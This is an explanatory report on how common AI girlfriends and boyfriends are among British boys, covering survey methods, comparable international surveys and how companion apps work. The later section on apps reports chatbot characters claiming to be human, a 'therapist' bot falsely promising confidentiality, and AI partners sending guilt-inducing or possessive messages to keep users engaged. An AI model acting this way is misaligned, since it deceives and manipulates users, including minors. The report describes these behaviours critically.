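Two other complications matter much less. Boys differ in how many peers they know about, but if half knew about two and half about 18, the prevalence would be 2.4% instead of the 2.2% for ten each. The 20% may also include boys who have an AI partner themselves, as Mowbray's account in the Telegraph implies. In that case, each boy counts among the people he knows about, and the estimate falls from 2.2% to 2.0%.

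### Secrecy

A boy who would tell his friends about a girlfriend might not tell them about a chatbot. If boys know about only half of their peers' AI partners, the true prevalence is twice the figure in the table. With ten peers, it would be 4.4% instead of 2.2%. If they know about only one in nine, it would be about 20%, so the press claim could happen to be true if boys were extremely secretive.

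Researchers use the term "transmission rate" for the share of a person's acquaintances who know that the person belongs to the group being counted. The rate varies a great deal. *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, Bao and Niu, 2020), a review of ways to estimate the size of hidden groups, cites a study in which HIV-positive people said only 49% of their relatives knew of their infection.

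Researchers can measure the transmission rate only by questioning members of the hidden group. Salganik, Mello and colleagues did this in *The Game of Contacts* (2011) with 294 heavy drug users in the Brazilian city of Curitiba. Each participant drew cards with 24 first names on them, one at a time, and said how many people they knew with each name. For each of those people, the participant placed a toy block on a board. The block's position showed whether that person used drugs and whether that person knew the participant did. Using names gave the researchers a varied sample of acquaintances, whereas participants choosing for themselves might have thought mainly of close friends.

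Nobody has played this game with boys who have AI partners, and the comments in *Boys and Bots* are mixed on whether such boys hide it. One boy calls an AI girlfriend "a really neckbeard thing", using slang for an unkempt, socially awkward man, which suggests a good reason to keep quiet about having one. But the boy who lost his best friend to an AI companion says the friend now walks around school "like he's a demigod", so that friend is hardly hiding it.

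A survey of American teenagers suggests how much secrecy can matter. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, found that 10% of teenagers personally knew someone who had been the subject of a fake nude picture, and 6% said it had happened to them. If each teenager had known about ten peers, a prevalence of 6% would mean that 46% knew a victim. The 10% fits the formula only if each teenager would hear about fewer than two peers. With that same number of peers, the British figure of 20% would imply that about 12% have an AI partner.

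That comparison is loose, because a victim of a fake nude probably has stronger reasons to stay silent than a boy who chose to download an app, and false answers may have inflated the 6%. Still, Thorn's result is a reason not to treat the table's low percentages as likely to be accurate.

Loneliness has a similar effect to secrecy. If the boys with AI partners are the ones with few friends, fewer classmates will know about them, and they will turn up too rarely in other people's answers even if they hide nothing. Maghsoudi, Baneshi and colleagues (2014), in *Network Scale-Up Correction Factors for Population Size Estimation*, treat this as a separate source of error, which they call low popularity. To measure it among drug injectors and sex workers in Iran, they asked members of both groups and 600 members of the general public how many people they knew with each of 20 first names, then compared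 the answers.

### Friends who resemble each other

If one boy in a boys' school year group of 150 has an AI girlfriend, and only his class of 30 knows, his 29 classmates would all truthfully say that they know someone with an AI partner. Those 29 boys are 19% of the year group, although only one boy in the 150 has an AI partner.

The 1,018 boys in the survey came from 11 regions, so a single pupil widely known to have an AI partner cannot explain the national result. But the result could arise if every year group had one such boy, and a teacher might see nothing unusual in a year group like that.

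Now suppose that five boys in the year have AI girlfriends, a prevalence of 3.3%. If there is one of these boys in each class, 145 of the 150 boys (97%) know somebody else with an AI girlfriend. If all five are in the same class, perhaps because one of them showed the others the app, only the 30 boys in that class (20%) do. So when users are friends with each other, the same 20% can correspond to several times as many users.

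People who share a habit often know each other. In a study of heroin use in 14 American communities, Kadushin, Killworth and colleagues (2006) found that drug users in particular tended to know other people in their own group. *Perceived peer norms, health risk behaviors, and clustering of risk behaviors*, a study of young Palestinians, shows the same pattern. On average, young men who had tried drugs estimated that 17% of their friends used them, while those who had never tried them estimated 1%. Some of that gap may come from drug users assuming others are like them.

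It is unclear whether AI partners spread through friendships. A boy can find one on his own through an advert. If boys find them this way, users would be more scattered than drug users, who usually need to know someone who sells.

### Rumours, jokes and different meanings

False reports spread through acquaintances just as true ones do. Suppose no boy in the country had an AI partner, but one in 135 had a reputation for having one because of a rumour, a boast or a running joke. If each boy knew the gossip about 30 peers, 20% would still say they knew someone with an AI partner. Teenage boys tease each other about girlfriends, and "he's got an AI girlfriend" is an obvious way to insult a boy who has never had a date.

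A boy who repeats a rumour is answering sincerely, unlike bored or dishonest respondents who give false answers, so a trap question would not catch him.

The boys may also have interpreted "AI partner" differently. One might count a friend who flirted with a chatbot once as a joke, while another might count only a friend who says goodnight to the same character every evening. The published result doesn't include definitions of "girlfriend" or "boyfriend", or specify whether past relationships count. If the boys used broad definitions, more of them would report knowing someone with an AI partner, and the 20% figure would be less worrying.

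The word "someone" is just as imprecise, because it also covers girls, adults and strangers from online games. Even a perfect correction for how many people each boy knows would therefore not give the share of boys aged 12 to 16 who have an AI partner.

### The network scale-up method

Researchers can use the network scale-up method to estimate how common something is from what people report about their acquaintances. The method began after the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, when a group of researchers wanted to estimate how many people had died. One of them asked people around the city how many of the dead they had known. Health researchers have since used the method to estimate the size of groups at high risk of HIV, such as drug users and sex workers, whose members are hard to find and may not admit to belonging.

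The research group's first model, described in a review by Laga and colleagues, started from the chance that a person knows nobody in the hidden group. It is essentially the acquaintance formula above, averaged over people who know different numbers of others. The model can place the hidden group's size between those of two groups of known size. Suppose 15% of boys know a boy from a group that makes up 1% of all boys, and 25% know one from a group that makes up 2%. If boys with AI partners were equally visible and 20% of boys knew one, their prevalence would be between 1% and 2%.

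Later versions ask how many people in the hidden group a respondent knows, instead of whether he knows any. A boy who knows one person with an AI partner and a boy who knows six both answer yes to the second question, so it throws away most of the information. With counts, the basic formula is a simple proportion, which Habecker, Dombrowski and Khan (2015), in *Improving the Network Scale-Up Estimator*, write as:

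m / c = e / t

Here m is the number of people the respondent knows in the hidden group, c is the number of people he knows in total, e is the size of the hidden group and t is the size of the population. In an example from Salganik and colleagues, if someone knows 600 people and three of them use illicit drugs, the estimate is that 0.5% of the population does. One person's answer is nearly useless on its own, so researchers add up the answers of a large random sample.

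Few people could say how many others they know, so researchers estimate that too. According to *Describing the safety of abortion at the population level*, they typically ask how many people each respondent knows in around 20 groups of known size, such as people named Smith. If the groups together make up 2% of the population and a respondent knows 12 people in them, he probably knows about 600 people in all.

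The usual definition of "knowing" someone is that you know each other and have been in contact within the last two years. That would rule out a YouTuber who talks about his AI girlfriend, and a boy from another school whom the respondent has only heard about.

Laga and colleagues describe several errors that remain:

- Transmission error occurs when respondents do not know that an acquaintance belongs to the group. The usual correction is to divide the estimate by the transmission rate, so a rate of 0.5 doubles it.
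- Barrier effects arise because some people are more likely than others to know members of the group. Doctors know other doctors, for example. A representative sample reduces the problem but does not remove it.
- Recall error comes from counting acquaintances in a hurry. Respondents often have only about 30 seconds, and they tend to count too many people in small groups and too few in large ones.

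Some respondents also lie about whom they know. In one study the review cites, people questioned at home were reluctant to admit knowing sex workers. Boys who answered with a parent nearby may have been just as reluctant to admit that a friend had an AI girlfriend.

The method has a mixed record. Researchers can test it by estimating the size of groups whose true size is known. Kadushin and colleagues did so with 5,892 people and found an average ratio of 0.943 between the true sizes and the estimates, where 1 would be perfect. But overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average, and Laga and colleagues write that estimates for groups of known size are often far from the true size.

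The method is harder to test on hidden groups, because there is no known true figure to compare with. Ezoe and colleagues (2012), in *Population Size Estimation of Men Who Have Sex with Men*, used it in an internet survey in Japan. Their estimate, 2.87% of men, was similar to earlier results. They also estimated that respondents knew 364 people on average, against about 200 in previous Japanese studies. They considered these two network sizes not very far apart, but if respondents had reported the same acquaintances and the average network had been 200, the estimated prevalence would have been more than 5%.

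The results in Curitiba were worse. *Assessing Network Scale-up Estimates for Groups Most at Risk of HIV/AIDS* (Salganik, Fazito, Bertoni and co-authors, 2011) compared several estimates of the number of heavy drug users in the city. The scale-up estimates were five to ten times as high as those from standard methods, and the researchers could not tell which were right. UNAIDS and the World Health Organization had classed the method as "under development" in 2010. Work on its weak points continues. For instance, *Survey-Based Estimation of Probe Group Sizes in the Network Scale-up Method* (2025) uses a case study from Jordan to examine how to size the comparison groups when official figures are lacking.

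If even a purpose-built survey can differ from standard methods by a factor of up to ten, a single yes-or-no result from an online panel of boys cannot show how common AI partners are. The range of possible values in the table above is a better guide than any one of them.

### Questions that would have given a prevalence

The survey could also ask each boy whether he has an AI partner himself. Some boys who have one would deny it, but the answers would at least describe the boys surveyed rather than people they know. The question would need to define an AI partner, for example as a chatbot character that he has treated as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month.

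To estimate from respondents' acquaintances how common AI partners are, the survey would have needed to ask how many boys aged 12 to 16 each respondent knows who have an AI girlfriend or boyfriend. It would also have needed a way to estimate how many boys that age each respondent knows in total. First names would work well for this, because official birth records show how many boys were given each name, and a boy usually knows his friends' names even if he knows little else about them. If ten names covered 8% of boys that age and a respondent knew 12 boys with those names, his estimated total would be about 150 boys.

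Researchers could follow up by asking each boy how he knows about the AI partner. "He told me" and "I've seen the chats" are better evidence than "everyone says so". Asking whether he has met the person face to face would separate school friends from online contacts.

The last unknown is how secret boys keep their AI partners, and only boys who have one can report that. Feehan and Salganik (2014), in *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method*, proposed a version of the method that uses their answers directly. The number of times that boys report a friend with an AI partner must equal the number of boys with AI partners multiplied by the average number of boys who know about each of them. If 1,000 boys made 300 such reports, and 15 others knew about each boy with an AI partner, there would be 20 of them per 1,000, or 2%. But researchers must first find enough boys who admit to having an AI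 partner. If 2% of the 1,018 boys had one and all of them admitted it, there would be about 20 to ask.

A simpler option is to ask only about the respondent's closest friend. This sets d to 1 in the acquaintance formula, so the share who answer yes is an estimate of the prevalence, and researchers don't need to know how many people each respondent knows. One such question would have made the British survey far more informative.

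### The case for asking about others

Teenagers sometimes report things about a friend that they won't admit about themselves. *Direct and indirect estimation of adolescent sexual intercourse and contraceptive use* (Bell, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) tested the best-friend question in Rajasthan, India, where sex and relationships before marriage carry a heavy stigma. Interviewers asked 904 girls aged 15 to 19 about their own experience and then about their closest female friend of the same age. Of the unmarried girls, 4.3% said they had ever had a partner, compared with 11.6% for unmarried friends, after adjustments to make the friends resemble the girls in the sample.

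If girls and their friends are alike, the two figures should match. The gap is most likely because many girls hid their own relationships, although gossip could also have raised the figure for friends. Asking about friends made less difference to reports of sex. Among unmarried girls, 2.4% reported it for themselves and 3.8% for friends, a difference small enough to be chance.

Bell and colleagues also found that, of the girls who had had sex and had a close friend, 80.3% had told her about it. To correct for secrecy, they multiplied the friends' figure by 1.25 (1 divided by 0.803). The question has another advantage, because a best friend knows much more than the average classmate.

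Its main weakness, which is serious for research on AI partners, is that it misses people without close friends. About 12% of the girls had none, and they were poorer and less educated than the others. The researchers filled the gap with estimates based on the girls' backgrounds. A British version would also miss friendless boys, because they are nobody's best friend, and they may be the boys most likely to have an AI girlfriend. A survey would need to ask boys about themselves as well.

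The "know someone" question measures how visible AI partners have become. A 13-year-old who believes that a friend has an AI girlfriend may come to see having one as normal, as something to try or as something to laugh at, even if the friend was joking. A teacher planning a lesson on the subject can expect about one boy in five to have somebody in mind already.

Visibility is also fairly easy to track. If Male Allies UK put the same question to a similar sample every year, a rise from 20% to 40% would show that AI partners had become more familiar to boys. It would not show that twice as many boys had one, because boys might just have become less embarrassed about telling their friends.

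## What surveys find when they ask teenagers about their own use

Asking teenagers about their own lives measures prevalence directly, with no need to guess how many friends they have or what those friends tell them. Several organisations have asked teenagers about their own use of chatbots, mostly in the United States. However, the survey most similar to the British one also groups teenagers together with their friends.

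### An American survey with almost the same result

Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025), in *Hand in Hand*, reported that 19% of American high-school students said they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with AI in the past school year. Their employer, the Center for Democracy and Technology, is a Washington non-profit that campaigns for civil rights in the digital world. It surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, roughly ages 14 to 18, online between June and August 2025, using quotas and weighting to match the national population.

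A girl with an AI boyfriend and a girl whose best friend had one would both have said yes, and the report counts them together. So the 19%, like the British 20%, doesn't measure how many respondents had an AI partner themselves.

Some press coverage missed the distinction here too. The trade magazine GovTech wrote that nearly one in five students had used AI to form a romantic relationship, without mentioning friends. Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* was more accurate because its headline adds "or knows someone who has", although "someone" is broader than the question's "friend".

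The gap between 19% and 20% is well within the margin of error, but the two surveys asked different questions. The American students could count themselves, which should raise their figure. Apart from themselves, they could count only friends, and only over one school year, which should lower it. They were also older than the British boys, and about half would have been girls. Still, separate surveys in two countries both found about one in five, so the British result is unlikely to be peculiar to one panel.

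Including friends in a question seems to raise the percentages less than one would expect. In the same survey, 67% of students had had a back-and-forth conversation with AI themselves, so nearly all students should have had a friend who had. Yet only 66% said that they or a friend had used AI to learn more about topics outside class, the most common purpose on the list, and 53% said the same about getting help with homework when the teacher had forbidden it. Many students evidently answered only for themselves or didn't know what their friends did with chatbots. If they answered the romance question the same way, many of the 19% may have been describing their own experience.

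The 19% figure also varies with how much AI students reported at school. Of those who reported at most one use of AI in their classes, 9% said yes to the romance question, compared with 32% of those who reported four to six uses. Laird and colleagues present this as one of the risks of AI in schools. Careless answers could produce the same pattern, because a student who ticks every box ends up in the group with the most AI at school and also reports an AI romance. The share who had heard of a deepfake of someone connected with their school rose just as steeply between the two groups, from 16% to 61%. Some of the increase in reported romance may be real, since a teenager who often uses AI in lessons has more chances to try it for other things.

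### How many have used any chatbot

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) is the closest survey in time to the British one. The research company SSRS questioned 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 between 18 and 26 March 2026, two months after the British boys answered theirs. The survey asked whether they had ever used AI chatbots, and named ChatGPT, Gemini and four others as examples. Overall, 67% had, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12, 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. At those rates, about 70% of a group spread evenly from 12 to 16 would have used a chatbot.

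A second American survey found higher chatbot use. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 in schools across the country, and 90% had used a chatbot. The samples are too large for chance to explain the 23-point gap between the two surveys. Some of the gap may come from what children understand by "chatbot", since Common Sense Media got a similar figure, 86%, when it counted every kind of AI, including the summaries at the top of Google's search results.

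These results best fit the longer wording of the British 85%, under which about 70% of the boys had used a chatbot and another 15% only knew somebody who had. Under the shorter wording, 85% had had a conversation with one themselves. That is well above Common Sense Media's rate but below the JED Foundation's, so the heading of *Boys and Bots* could still be right.

Even with the longer wording, 15% of boys neither use a chatbot nor know anyone who does, which is implausible if 70% use one. The boys may have partly ignored the words about friends, as the American students also seem to have done.

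If the boys thought only of companions, as Male Allies UK's examples might imply, the figure looks too high. When Laird and colleagues asked students whether they or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion, 42% said yes, half the British result. The same share said yes to mental health support. The report doesn't give a combined figure for the two uses, but it would be higher than 42%, and it would be much lower than 85% only if the two groups overlap heavily.

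In the Common Sense Media survey, older children were more likely to have used a chatbot, as one would expect when the question is whether they have ever used one. But the British figure peaks at 14, at 90%. With around 200 boys of each age, that peak could easily be chance.

Asking teenagers whether they have ever used a chatbot doesn't measure how often they use one. The polling company Gallup surveyed young people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries in 2026. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that those in Britain, the United States and Canada showed the least interest in AI. Only 20% in these countries used it at least once a day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month, or not at all. Even if 85% of British boys have talked to a chatbot at some point, many of them may have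 done so only a handful of times.

### Companionship

Survey results on AI companions, as opposed to chatbots, depend heavily on how "companion" is defined. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) is the source of the much-repeated figure that 72% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 have used an AI companion at least once. It also found that 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. According to Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025), the survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters" that a teenager can message or speak to at any time, a definition meant to exclude AI assistants and homework tools.

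Many of the teenagers probably counted ChatGPT as a companion anyway. In March 2026, 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17 had used a chatbot of any kind. If 72% had already used a companion the year before, nearly every teenager who had tried a chatbot must also have tried a companion, which is hard to believe. When asked how they used companions, 46% said as a tool or program, which also suggests that many were thinking of chatbots like ChatGPT.

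The brands children name also suggest that few have a companion app as their main AI. In the 2026 survey, Common Sense Media asked children which AI they used most often and let them answer in their own words. ChatGPT came first with 40%, and Google's products second with 24%. The published list goes down to Claude, at 1%, and includes no companion app. The list doesn't show how many use a companion app alongside their main AI, because a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework and Character.AI at bedtime would probably name ChatGPT.

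In Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the press release for the earlier survey, the organisation called companion use "mainstream teen behavior". Its narrower results support that description less well. One third of the teenagers used companions for social interaction and relationships. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, from an association of Californian school boards, breaks this third down, with teenagers able to give more than one answer:

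- 18% used them for conversation or to practise social skills.
- 12% used them for emotional or mental health support.
- 12% used them for role-playing or imaginative scenarios.
- 9% used them as a friend or best friend.
- 8% used them for romantic or flirtatious interactions.

Only the last two resemble what most adults would picture when they hear that a child has an AI companion. A boy who uses AI to practise asking for a Saturday job falls in the third, even though he has no AI friend.

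Gallup also found a figure of 33% in a survey with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. According to Antipov (2026), in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* ("The algorithm will listen but won't save you"), the survey covered 15,925 people and ran from 28 May to 21 August 2026. Of these young people, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. These figures combine all 16 countries, and the British share may be smaller because AI use in general is low in Britain. Most of the respondents were also older than the boys in *Boys and Bots*.

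Gallup's respondents were not especially attached to their AI companions. In most countries, they were more likely to give the relationship a medium rating than a high or low one. Almost half of users in Australia rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

At least three-quarters of companion users also had a strong friendship in person. About 93% of all those surveyed had one, and even if the remaining 7% had all used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the 33% who had. Companion users did report more loneliness than the others, though Gallup could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. Common Sense Media found a similar link between loneliness and AI use in general. Of children who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never.

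In September 2026 Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, published a survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. According to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), more than a third said they had an AI companion. Most of them said they would open up to it more readily than to certain friends or family members. "Having" a companion sounds ongoing, whereas Gallup's question covers anyone who has used AI in that way. But the two surveys found similar shares, which suggests that young people do not distinguish very carefully between the two.

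### Support and confiding

Questions about emotional support are just as open to interpretation. In *Gen Z's loneliness crisis is driving many to lean on AI chatbots* (2026), the youth marketing company YPulse cites a finding that 39% of 11- to 18-year-olds in England use chatbots for support.

The 39% figure is a poor measure of how many teenagers rely on a chatbot when they are unwell, because "support" can mean asking ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam or telling it about serious depression. *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026) describes rapid growth in such use, so any estimate will soon be out of date.

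More teenagers have confided in a chatbot than would turn to one first. In the 2026 American survey, 37% of children who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of all the children surveyed. When Common Sense Media asked whom they would turn to first with such a problem, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% chose a chatbot.

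Thirty-six percent of British boys sometimes prefer AI to friends and family, but the figures were lower when another survey offered British children a starker choice. Gill's essay for the American Institute for Boys and Men, *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, cites a 2025 survey by Internet Matters in which a quarter of vulnerable children and 12% of other children said they would rather talk to AI than to a real person.

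### Romance

The closest direct figure to the British 20% is the 8% of American teenagers who used AI companions for romantic or flirtatious interactions. It measures teenagers' own use, but it covers much more than having a partner. It includes both a girl who flirts with a vampire on Character.AI for one evening and a boy who has talked to the same AI girlfriend every night for a year. The share with an AI partner must be smaller than 8%, unless some teenagers who had one didn't report it.

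Jokes and careless answers may also have inflated the figure. If 3% of the teenagers ticked the box for fun, they would account for more than a third of the 8%.

If 8% of the students in the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey had had an AI romance, and each student also knew whether five friends had had one, about 39% should have said yes under the acquaintance formula, but only 19% did. Either most flirting with chatbots never becomes what a teenager would call a relationship, or friends do not hear about it.

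Older groups report more use. Gill cites a report by the Wheatley Institute, a research centre at Brigham Young University, in which around a third of men aged 18 to 30 had used an AI romantic companion. More than a third of those users, or roughly one young man in nine, spent over an hour a week with one. Adults can sign up for any app they like, so these answers are a poor guide to what 13-year-olds do. But they show that the share of people who have ever tried something can be much larger than the share who use it regularly.

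The table sets the results side by side, from any chatbot at the top to a current AI partner at the bottom.

| Question | Survey and respondents | Whose use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used a chatbot | JED Foundation, reported by NPR; US, 9–17 | Own | 90% |
| Ever used a chatbot | Common Sense Media, 2026; US, 9–17 | Own | 67% |
| Had a back-and-forth conversation with AI | Laird and colleagues; US, about 14–18 | Own | 67% |
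| Used a chatbot | Male Allies UK; UK boys, 12–16 | Own or an acquaintance's (longer wording) | 85% |
| Used AI as a friend or companion | Laird and colleagues | Own or a friend's | 42% |
| Used AI as a companion | Gallup, reported by Gault; 16 countries, 15–22 | Own | 33% |
| Use a companion as a friend or best friend | Common Sense Media, 2025, reported by CSBA; US, 13–17 | Own | 9% |
| Know someone with an AI "girlfriend" or "boyfriend" | Male Allies UK | An acquaintance's | 20% |
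| Had a romantic relationship with AI | Laird and colleagues | Own or a friend's | 19% |
| Use a companion for romance or flirting | Common Sense Media, 2025, reported by CSBA | Own | 8% |
| Have an AI partner now | None of these surveys' figures | Own | Unknown |

The percentages fall sharply as the questions become more intimate, and they are higher when the questions also cover friends or acquaintances. For companionship, the figure is 42% when friends are included, while 9% of teenagers say they use a companion as a friend themselves. For romance, the corresponding figures are 19% and 8%. These comparisons are rough because the questions came from different surveys and their wording does not match exactly.

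The British 20% is consistent with these results if read as the share of boys who know someone with an AI partner. It is equally consistent if some of the boys were counting themselves, as Mowbray's Telegraph article implies, because students in the American survey that found 19% could also count themselves.

The Male Allies UK figure does not fit the American results if it is read as the share of boys who have an AI partner. It would be two and a half times the American figure for romance and flirting combined. The American figure covers both sexes, but even if all the teenagers it counts were boys, they would make up only about 16% of American boys. British boys would have to be far more interested in AI romance than American boys, and Gallup found low AI use in both countries.

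If British boys resemble American teenagers, about 8% may have flirted with an AI character, and fewer would have an AI partner. That 8% is higher than any prevalence in the earlier table of acquaintances, which ranges from 0.2% to 4.4%. The two estimates are compatible if flirting is more common than having a partner, or if boys hide much of this from their friends.

### Boys and girls

Male Allies UK questioned no girls, although headlines about its survey presented AI partners as a boys' problem. In the surveys that included both, boys were not the heavier users. Common Sense Media found in 2025 that 31% of boys had never used an AI companion, compared with 25% of girls. If the survey included about 500 of each, the six-point gap would only just exceed its margin of error, so it is weak evidence that girls use companions more, but better evidence that boys do not use them much more. In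 2026 the organisation found similar rates of AI use among boys and girls.

Boys and girls differ more in what they use AI for. Among teenagers who used AI, 94% of boys and 80% of girls had used it for entertainment or fun. According to Gill, boys tend to use companions for practical purposes, such as schoolwork, fitness, gaming strategies and relationship advice, while girls are more likely to use them to talk, reflect on their feelings and rehearse conversations. Gill connects this with older research that found boys' friendships centre more on shared activities and girls' more on talking about themselves.

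Gill nevertheless thinks companions suit young men, because the companions tend to respond to a problem with a plan instead of an open-ended talk about feelings. He also expects the gap in use to close as companions become part of video games, for instance as AI teammates, though most boys have not yet tried such products.

In the 2026 survey, boys were also more likely than girls to say they knew a lot about how AI works (25% compared with 15%), but they were no better at telling true statements about it from false ones. Only about a third of all the children recognised as false the statement that AI is responsible for the things it says.

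These surveys don't establish whether boys are more likely than girls to have an AI partner. The 8% and 19% figures combine both sexes, and the young men in the Wheatley Institute's report are too old to represent schoolboys. Boys could be less interested in companions overall and still make up most of those who use them for romance. The simplest way to find out would be to ask boys and girls the same direct question in a British survey.

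## How companion apps make a partner and why boys say they appeal

A companion app and an assistant such as ChatGPT can run on the same kind of language model. The difference is in what the company builds around it. Gill lists three properties that set companion apps apart:

- Adaptivity means that the app picks up the user's tastes and mood and adjusts its replies to them.
- Engagement means that the app starts conversations and refers back to earlier ones, so that each chat continues the last.
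- Attachment means that the app presents a character with a name, a face and a voice, whose messages express care and loyalty.

A companion app's commercial success depends on the depth and length of the user's relationship with it, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining companion chatbot*.

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular apps: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. In November 2025 the researchers, most of them at Trinity College Dublin, opened an account on each, followed a script, bought subscriptions and recorded what appeared on the screen. They did not test Character.AI or Candy AI, which Mowbray names among the most popular apps for creating AI partners, so some details may differ on those two.

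### From the advert to the first message

The boy who saw Candy AI advertised on YouTube told Male Allies UK that the adverts were "all over my feed" every time he went there. Another said adverts promise to make boys more popular and to make it easier to speak to girls. Young people Mowbray interviewed described the same promises. A 13-year-old Mowbray calls Simon said he found out about AI girlfriends from an online game. These accounts don't show how many boys see the adverts or sign up because of them.

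App stores do little to signal that these products are for adults. Rijo reports that Deepsee.io, a company that checks the quality of advertising space, found that 60% of 4,346 companion apps had a store rating open to minors. Over a thousand listings in Apple's store were rated 4+, which is for apps with no objectionable content. The ratings are based on what developers declare, and they can differ between stores. Of 306 apps available in both main stores, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ by Apple.

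Users state their age at sign-up, but it may be false unless the company checks it. Some apps then ask for much more. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika begins with a long questionnaire about what users want and their mental health, so the company holds intimate information about new users before their first chat.

### Choosing a character

Users can pick a ready-made character or design one, which Mowbray says takes less than five minutes. They choose a face, hair, a voice and a temperament, such as caring or "sassy and mean". *I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling* (Marigold and Logel, 2026) describes how Marigold, a relationship researcher, subscribed to Replika, picked a picture of an attractive middle-aged man and named the companion Nate. Even the boy who called AI girlfriends "a really neckbeard thing" told Male Allies UK it was good that you can design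 one to look exactly as you want.

Choosing a partner's appearance is not always free, and the prices can be unfair. Rauh and colleagues found that Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for any others.

A character's behaviour comes from a written description. JanitorAI's *The Basics*, a guide for people who write their own characters, lists the main parts: a personality, an optional scenario that can include the character's relationship to the user, and an opening message. Each time the user sends a message, the app gives the language model the description and the recent conversation, and the model produces a reply that fits both. When a boy picks "caring" from a menu instead, the app probably adds his choice to a description he never sees.

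JanitorAI recommends keeping the description and any other text the model should use throughout a chat under a total of 2,500 tokens, or roughly 1,900 English words. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models process. If the total is higher, the model may lose track of the conversation sooner.

A user who picks a ready-made character may not know what its description contains. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a relationship with an AI partner, almost entirely when they were between 18 and 25. One woman chose a Character.AI boyfriend who seemed like a gentleman, but he became insulting and possessive. Another user had based him on a character with a mental illness from a book the woman hadn't read.

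A chatbot playing a human character may also claim to be human. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked several characters in November 2026 whether they were human. On Character.AI, a time traveller and Oscar Wilde both said yes. One character on the app Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", while another said it was not quite human. Few users will believe they are chatting with Oscar Wilde, but an invented 19-year-old with a realistic photograph is more convincing. Mowbray cites Bangor University research in which most teenage users of AI companions believed their bots could think or understand.

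### Memory

A language model does not remember earlier conversations by itself. For a character to ask about a boy's maths test in a later conversation, the app has to save a note about the test and add it to the text the model receives before replying.

Users value a chatbot's ability to remember what they say. One boy told Male Allies UK that his chatbot "remembers everything I tell it". A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study said her AI partner would suddenly mention a small detail from days earlier, which made her feel that he cared about her.

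The apps remember less than their marketing suggests. Rauh and colleagues found misleading claims about what characters on Linky, Nomi and Replika could do, including that their memory was "infinite". A reviewer of HiWaifu complained that it lost track of the conversation. Paradot said it was creating memories, but when the researchers clicked to see them, it showed an offer to upgrade.

Saved chats can also end up with another company. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and said it would close the platform if it received no suitable bid, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the planned sale included private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of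 Columbia objected.

On 2 December the company named a buyer, which would receive the chats so that users could keep talking to their characters. The transfer excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needed court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

Users can't rely on a character's promises about privacy. When two American consumer groups tested Character.AI, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). The model generated what a therapist might say, but it doesn't control what the company keeps or sells.

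### Messages, voices and pictures

Companion apps contact users first. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested encouraged regular visits, for example with notifications or messages that expressed worry after an absence. Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for turning on notifications. Linky also sent many messages from strangers, and the researchers could not always tell whether they came from people or AI characters.

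These messages can intrude on the rest of a user's life. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants visited her real boyfriend, her AI partner sent notifications asking where she was and suggesting "I could be better".

Small design details make the conversation feel human without improving the answers. Rijo cites court documents describing Character.AI's typing indicators, pauses that imitate someone composing a message, and voices that say "um" and "uh".

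Pictures have a similar effect when they are good enough. A 15-year-old from Kent, whom Mowbray calls John, said his AI girlfriend on Candy AI "looked completely real". But Rauh and colleagues received pictures that were worse than the ones the apps displayed, including one with a badly formed hand. Image generation is often a paid feature, so users may not discover the difference until they have paid.

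### How the apps make money

Most companion apps are free to start. Character.AI's paid version costs $9.99 a month, but across companion apps fewer than 5% of users subscribe, according to Rijo. Companies therefore have to earn money from the rest through advertising and small purchases, or persuade more of them to subscribe.

HiWaifu played a full-screen video advert every time Rauh and colleagues opened a chat. All five apps sold their own currency, which users could spend on things like items for a character or better AI-generated content. These currencies make it harder for users to see how much real money they have spent, and a leftover balance gives them a reason to come back. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave out free currency each day and had levels that rose as the "relationship" with a character progressed. Linky also let users spend currency on random card draws, which the researchers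 classed as gambling.

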